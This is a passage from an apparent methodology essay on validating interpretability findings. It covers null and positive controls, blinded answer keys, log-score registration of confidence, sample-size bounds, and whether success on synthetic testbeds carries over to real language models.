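A null network lacks the mechanism in question. A network with random weights is a good null for a probe or an alignment map. It is a poor null for a whole account, because it can't add, so nobody would suggest that it carries. The estimating adders and an adder that has memorised all 10,000 sums are better nulls for the carry account. In a study of planted habits, the equivalent is a model that went through similar training without acquiring a habit. For claims about which components matter, *MechRL* (2026) suggests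 a comparison with a randomly chosen circuit of the same size.

Nulls show how often investigators find a mechanism that isn't there. Measuring how often they miss a real one requires a *positive control*, a case where the experimenters know the method should find something. For example, one of the adders could keep its carry in a single unit that any competent team should find. If a team misses it, that team's report that another adder has no carry deserves little weight.

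*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tested whether later text could affect a model's outputs at earlier positions, and checked the test by deliberately inserting faults that it should detect. Without that check, the paper would have wrongly reported that three models passed, because they had loaded in a broken state.

A positive control can also show that a measurement works in one place and fails in another. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how closely directions in a language model's activations aligned with a set of directions linked to moral content. At the position where the model decides whether to refuse a request, directions already linked to moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Because these known moral directions scored so low, Reblitz-Richardson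 concluded that a low score at that position could not show that a direction was unrelated to moral content. The evidence comes from a single research programme, which established each of its six problems on only one or two models.

The control may not work as intended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed directions that should have mattered for predicting particular concepts, and counted how often its test detected the removal. The test detected it 100% and 79% of the time at two layers of one small language model, but only 55% and 7% at two layers of a larger one. At the layer with 7% detection, the removal harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions in 93% of cases, so the intended effect was usually absent. The paper relied on the control only in the smaller model, where this never happened.

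### Keeping the answer secret and registering accounts

The investigators must not have built the networks, and whoever scores an account should not know who wrote it. Making sure that investigators don't already know the answer and can't guess it is harder. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent explained the components of six published circuits, and its explanations often matched those of the human experts. But the language model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues.

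The scoring may also have helped the agent. A second language model matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the experts', and one task had only two to choose from. A scorer that must choose between two options will be right about half the time even if the explanation is useless, so a study should let scorers answer "neither".

Two-digit addition has the same problem as those circuits, because researchers have written a lot about how networks do it. Tossing a coin to choose between twins helps, since an investigator can't look up the result of the toss in a publication. But the investigator may still know that the likely mechanisms are carrying and estimating, which makes the task easier than studying a network that nobody has explained.

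Before the reveal, each team registers its account, the rivals it considered, and its confidence in each claim. The experimenters can score the confidence by the negative logarithm of the probability that the team gave to the truth:

$$\text{penalty}=-\ln p$$

A team that is 90% confident that its adder carries gets a penalty of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. At 99%, the penalties are 0.01 and 4.61. A team minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real confidence. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) uses a score of this kind for mechanisms that AI systems propose to explain scientific observations.

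Errors are easier to avoid if investigators can tell which of their accounts are likely to be wrong. For example, if they assigned 60% confidence to most of the wrong accounts and 95% to most of the right ones, an engineer could avoid many errors by ignoring the low-confidence accounts. This wouldn't work if they were equally confident in both.

### Scoring each claim

After the reveal, the scorers judge each claim in an account separately. The table shows what the answer key must contain for each grade of claim about an adder.

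| Claim | What the key must contain | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| It adds correctly | The network's answers to all 10,000 problems | The claim is about an adder that gets 99 + 99 wrong |
| It carries | The intermediate values that the network uses | The claim is about an estimating adder |
| The carry is in two named units | The components that hold each value | The adder carries, but in other units |
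| No smaller set would do | The result of testing every smaller set | One of the two named units is enough |

Scorers should mark each of the four claims separately. A team that correctly says its adder carries but names the wrong units is wrong only about location. With a single combined mark, readers couldn't tell whether investigators usually get the algorithm wrong or only the location. Claims that the key can't settle should go into a separate category instead of counting as right.

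The scorers also need a way to compare accounts written in different terms. The solvers of Casper's digit puzzle, for example, wrote the same rule as Casper but expressed it differently. The scorers could compare the predictions each account makes. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* gives the written hypothesis to a language model that hasn't seen the answers and has it work out the direction in which each result should change. For the adders, someone who doesn't know the key could work out what the account predicts after each of 100 interventions. If two accounts predict the same results once their parts are renamed or rescaled, the scorers treat them as the same.

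Some teams will report finding no carry. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends treating such results as "not established", because a failed intervention shows only that one change, at one place and strength, had no detectable effect. The scorers should count these reports, and any networks the teams gave up on, so that the study doesn't look more successful than it was.

### Changing what the investigators can see

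The experimenters repeat the study with three levels of access. With behaviour-only access, investigators can enter problems and read the answers. At the next level they can also record activations, and at the highest level they can change them. One team could study the same network at all three levels, registering an account at each before the final reveal. This needs fewer networks, but people may defend their earlier account. Using separate teams avoids that problem, as does using AI investigators that start afresh at each level.

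How much evidence behaviour alone provides depends on who chooses the inputs. *RevengeBench* (2026) has AI agents work out 75 hidden game-playing programs. The agents watch each program play and can design opponents to draw out particular moves. Investigators studying an adder should likewise be free to choose their own problems. Otherwise, the comparison will overstate the benefit of recordings and interventions.

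The following results are invented. Suppose each level of access produces 60 successful accounts.

| Access | Wrong accounts among 60 successful ones | Error rate | 95% interval, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 27 | 45% | 32% to 58% |
| Recordings | 18 | 30% | 19% to 43% |
| Interventions | 12 | 20% | 11% to 32% |

The fall from 45% to 20% would be good evidence that internal access helps. The fall from 30% to 20% could easily be due to chance, so the experimenters would need more accounts to know whether adding interventions to recordings had helped.

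### How many accounts the study needs

The intervals in the table are wide because 60 accounts is a small sample. Narrowing the interval around 20% to about five points either way would take roughly 250 successful accounts. If only half of all accounts succeed, the investigators would have to produce 500.

Finding no errors would not show that there are none. If the true error rate is *e* and the accounts are independent, the chance that all 60 successful accounts are right is (1 − *e*)<sup>60</sup>. The largest *e* that still gives this result a 5% chance is

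$$e=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

After 60 successes without an error, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 successes without an error.

These figures assume that one account's being wrong tells us nothing about whether another is wrong. That is unlikely if the networks share a base model or training method, or if one AI agent wrote every account. Suppose the 60 accounts come from 12 families of five related networks. A standard correction gives the number of independent accounts that would provide as much information:

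$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of accounts, *m* is the size of a family, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a family. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 60 accounts provide as much information as 20 independent ones. The error rate is still 20%, but the interval widens to roughly 6% to 44%. With no errors, the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 14%. It may be higher, because the experimenters can't estimate *ρ* without errors. If they cautiously count each family as one account, the bound is 22%.

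Retraining a network on the same data in a different order adds less evidence than the number of networks suggests. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained models this way, the tools did about as well on the new models as on the originals. They tried this with only one habit, which their tools were generally poor at finding, so results for other habits might vary more. But the differences between training methods were much larger, which suggests that ten networks trained by ten different methods are more informative than ten trained by the same method on reordered data.

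### The nearest published figures

No published study seems to report the share of successful accounts that an answer key shows to be wrong, though a few report figures that look similar.

Geng and colleagues' rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are probably the nearest to a measure of how often the inference misleads, but they measure how often two behavioural scores give different answers about which of two circuits is better. Because the same circuit can appear in many pairs, Geng and colleagues say that the rates describe the particular sets of circuits they compared. In a study by He and colleagues, the field's usual practice of scoring circuits on a batch of prompts supported a false claim in 38% of tests with 100 prompts. That is a false-positive rate, because they chose claims they knew to be false. The error rate also depends on how many of the claims people make are true.

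*CircuitKIT* (2026) is closer to this kind of study. It ran several search methods on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task and compared the 15 attention heads that each method ranked highest with 15 heads from the published circuit. Three methods scored perfectly on reproducing the model's behaviour when researchers copied activations between runs, but each found only nine or ten of the published heads. That is an error rate of 33% to 40% for individual heads if the published circuit is correct, though the circuit comes from human analysis, which can be wrong. In another model, Haklay and colleagues checked a head that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word, and found that it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of 150 texts.

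### From testbeds to ordinary networks

If the study yields an error rate of 20%, an engineer with a successful account of another network can't assume that the account has a 20% chance of being wrong, because the rate depends on how many of the study's accounts were right to begin with. The next table completes the invented results for investigators who could intervene, assuming they proposed 120 accounts in all.

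| | Right accounts | Wrong accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Failed | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 53 | 67 | 120 |

About 91% of the right accounts succeeded, and 18% of the wrong ones. Suppose large language models are much harder to explain, and only 10% of investigators' accounts of them are right, compared with 44% in the study. If right and wrong accounts still succeed at the same rates, then by Bayes' rule 64% of the accounts that succeed will be wrong. The engineer should therefore take the two success rates from the study, but estimate separately how often people propose the right account of a network like theirs.

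Even the success rates may not hold elsewhere, because the 18% for wrong accounts is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that eight of the 67 wrong accounts described the network's twin and all eight succeeded, while only four of the other 59 (7%) did. If half of the wrong accounts elsewhere described a twin, 53% of wrong accounts there would succeed. The error rate would then be 43%, even if investigators were right as often as in the study. This is another reason to report results for twins separately.

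Testbeds can also make mechanisms unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models, each trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to baking, the difference for the cake-baking model decoded into terms such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about cakes.

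An AI investigator that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. Without the information, the best investigator did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was fairly low, since naming the general topic was enough for the false-fact models. Under a stricter standard, which required specific details for those models, the rates were 30% with the information and 1% without it.

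Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could improve by always favouring it. When they removed the trace to test this, all three models they examined got worse at predicting their training documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the models had learned to favour the subject everywhere. The third had changed so much in training that its result for ordinary text was hard to interpret. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so a method that succeeds by reading the trace may fail on a behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training.

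Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, and Minder and colleagues recommend using as much as possible while still letting the model learn what it is supposed to. Szablewski and colleagues found that this helped less reliably. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the activation oracle did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two, and about the same in four. The more realistic of their methods put the habit into the model's original training data and usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

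Zhong and colleagues argue that failure on easy networks is still informative, because a method that performs poorly on Pando's simple planted rules is unlikely to work in a real audit. Success is less reassuring, because the simplicity of the rules may explain it. The argument has exceptions, because a network that is easy for people can be difficult for a particular tool. Gupta and colleagues' networks may have been difficult in this way for the gradient-based search method.

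*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a wider concern that findings from synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. Gupta and colleagues tried to check this for their own synthetic networks. They trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, used a search method to discard components from both kinds, and compared how much accuracy the networks lost as the method discarded more. Accuracy losses in their synthetic networks tracked those in the ordinary networks more closely than losses in compiled networks did. This is some evidence that their networks are realistic, but it concerns only how the search method behaves. Nobody knows whether the method's conclusions about the ordinary networks were right.

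Experimenters could instead measure the error rate on a series of increasingly realistic networks: compiled networks, then networks trained to follow a circuit, then larger networks with the circuit embedded among many other tasks. If the rate stays near 20% throughout, it is more likely to be near 20% at the next step. If it climbs from 10% to 20% to 40%, an engineer working on a large language model should expect a rate above 40%.

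### Whether the answer key is the only right answer

An antirealist can object that the study compares an investigator's description of a network with one the experimenters prefer because they wrote it, not with the truth. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes how a network could have two circuits that share few connections and reproduce its behaviour equally well. If the answer key contains only one of them, the scorers will mark down investigators who found the other, although their description might be just as useful.

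A realist would reply that the experimenters, besides describing the network, built or trained it so that changing certain parts would have certain effects, and then checked those effects. If an investigator says an adder carries, and forcing the supposed carry to 0 leaves 47 + 38 at 85, the prediction from that account is false. Someone who thinks accounts are only tools for prediction and control should also call that an error. More interventions may also reveal differences between two circuits that reproduce behaviour equally well, as they did for the two units that each copied the input.

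The reply works only for disagreements that some intervention can settle. Suppose the key lists one component as computing the carry, and an investigator says that two overlapping patterns of activity compute it together. If both descriptions correctly predict the result of every intervention anyone has thought of, the key's only advantage is that the experimenters had it in mind. That doesn't guarantee it is the better description, because training can produce structure that nobody planned.

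The experimenters don't have to resolve this before running the study, as long as they report two error rates. Of the 12 wrong accounts in the invented results, perhaps five made a false prediction about an intervention, and the other seven contradicted the key but made no false prediction. A realist who trusts the key would count all 12 and report an error rate of 20%, while a pragmatist would count only the five and report 8%. If the two rates are close, the philosophical dispute makes little difference to someone who wants to use the accounts. If they are far apart, readers need to know which standard a published error rate assumes.

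### What the result could show about other sciences

The no-miracles argument depends on the claim that false theories rarely succeed. A study of networks could cast doubt on this claim as a general rule by showing that investigators often produce false accounts that pass demanding tests, including tests of new predictions. Realists about physics would then have to explain why physics is different. They might say that physical theories pass many more kinds of test than an account of an adder does, or that physicists have had longer to look for rival theories.

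A low error rate would help realists less. People design networks and choose what the networks learn, so the mechanisms may suit human ideas better than the rest of nature does. Investigators can also rerun a network and change any part of it, which astronomers can't do with a galaxy. And the study wouldn't supply the base rate for scientific theories in general, which Magnus and Callender thought nobody could find. It would measure how often people propose the right account of a network, which is weak evidence of how often physicists propose the right theory of matter.

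The result would also not address the question that divided Putnam and Laudan most sharply, which is whether the things that successful theories describe exist. Misidentifying what a unit does is a different mistake from believing in something that doesn't exist, such as the aether, and investigators might make one mistake more often than the other.

Other sciences can build their own testbeds, as Genkin and Engel did with simulated nerve cells. The choice of answer key also limits what these testbeds can show. *Unsatz* scores programs by their behaviour, so any program equivalent to the true one passes. Its results show how widely a program's predictions hold, not whether its parts match those of the true program. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* takes its hidden mechanisms from published papers, so it can measure how well AI systems recover what scientists already believe. If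 the scientists are wrong, an AI system that agrees with them still gets full marks.
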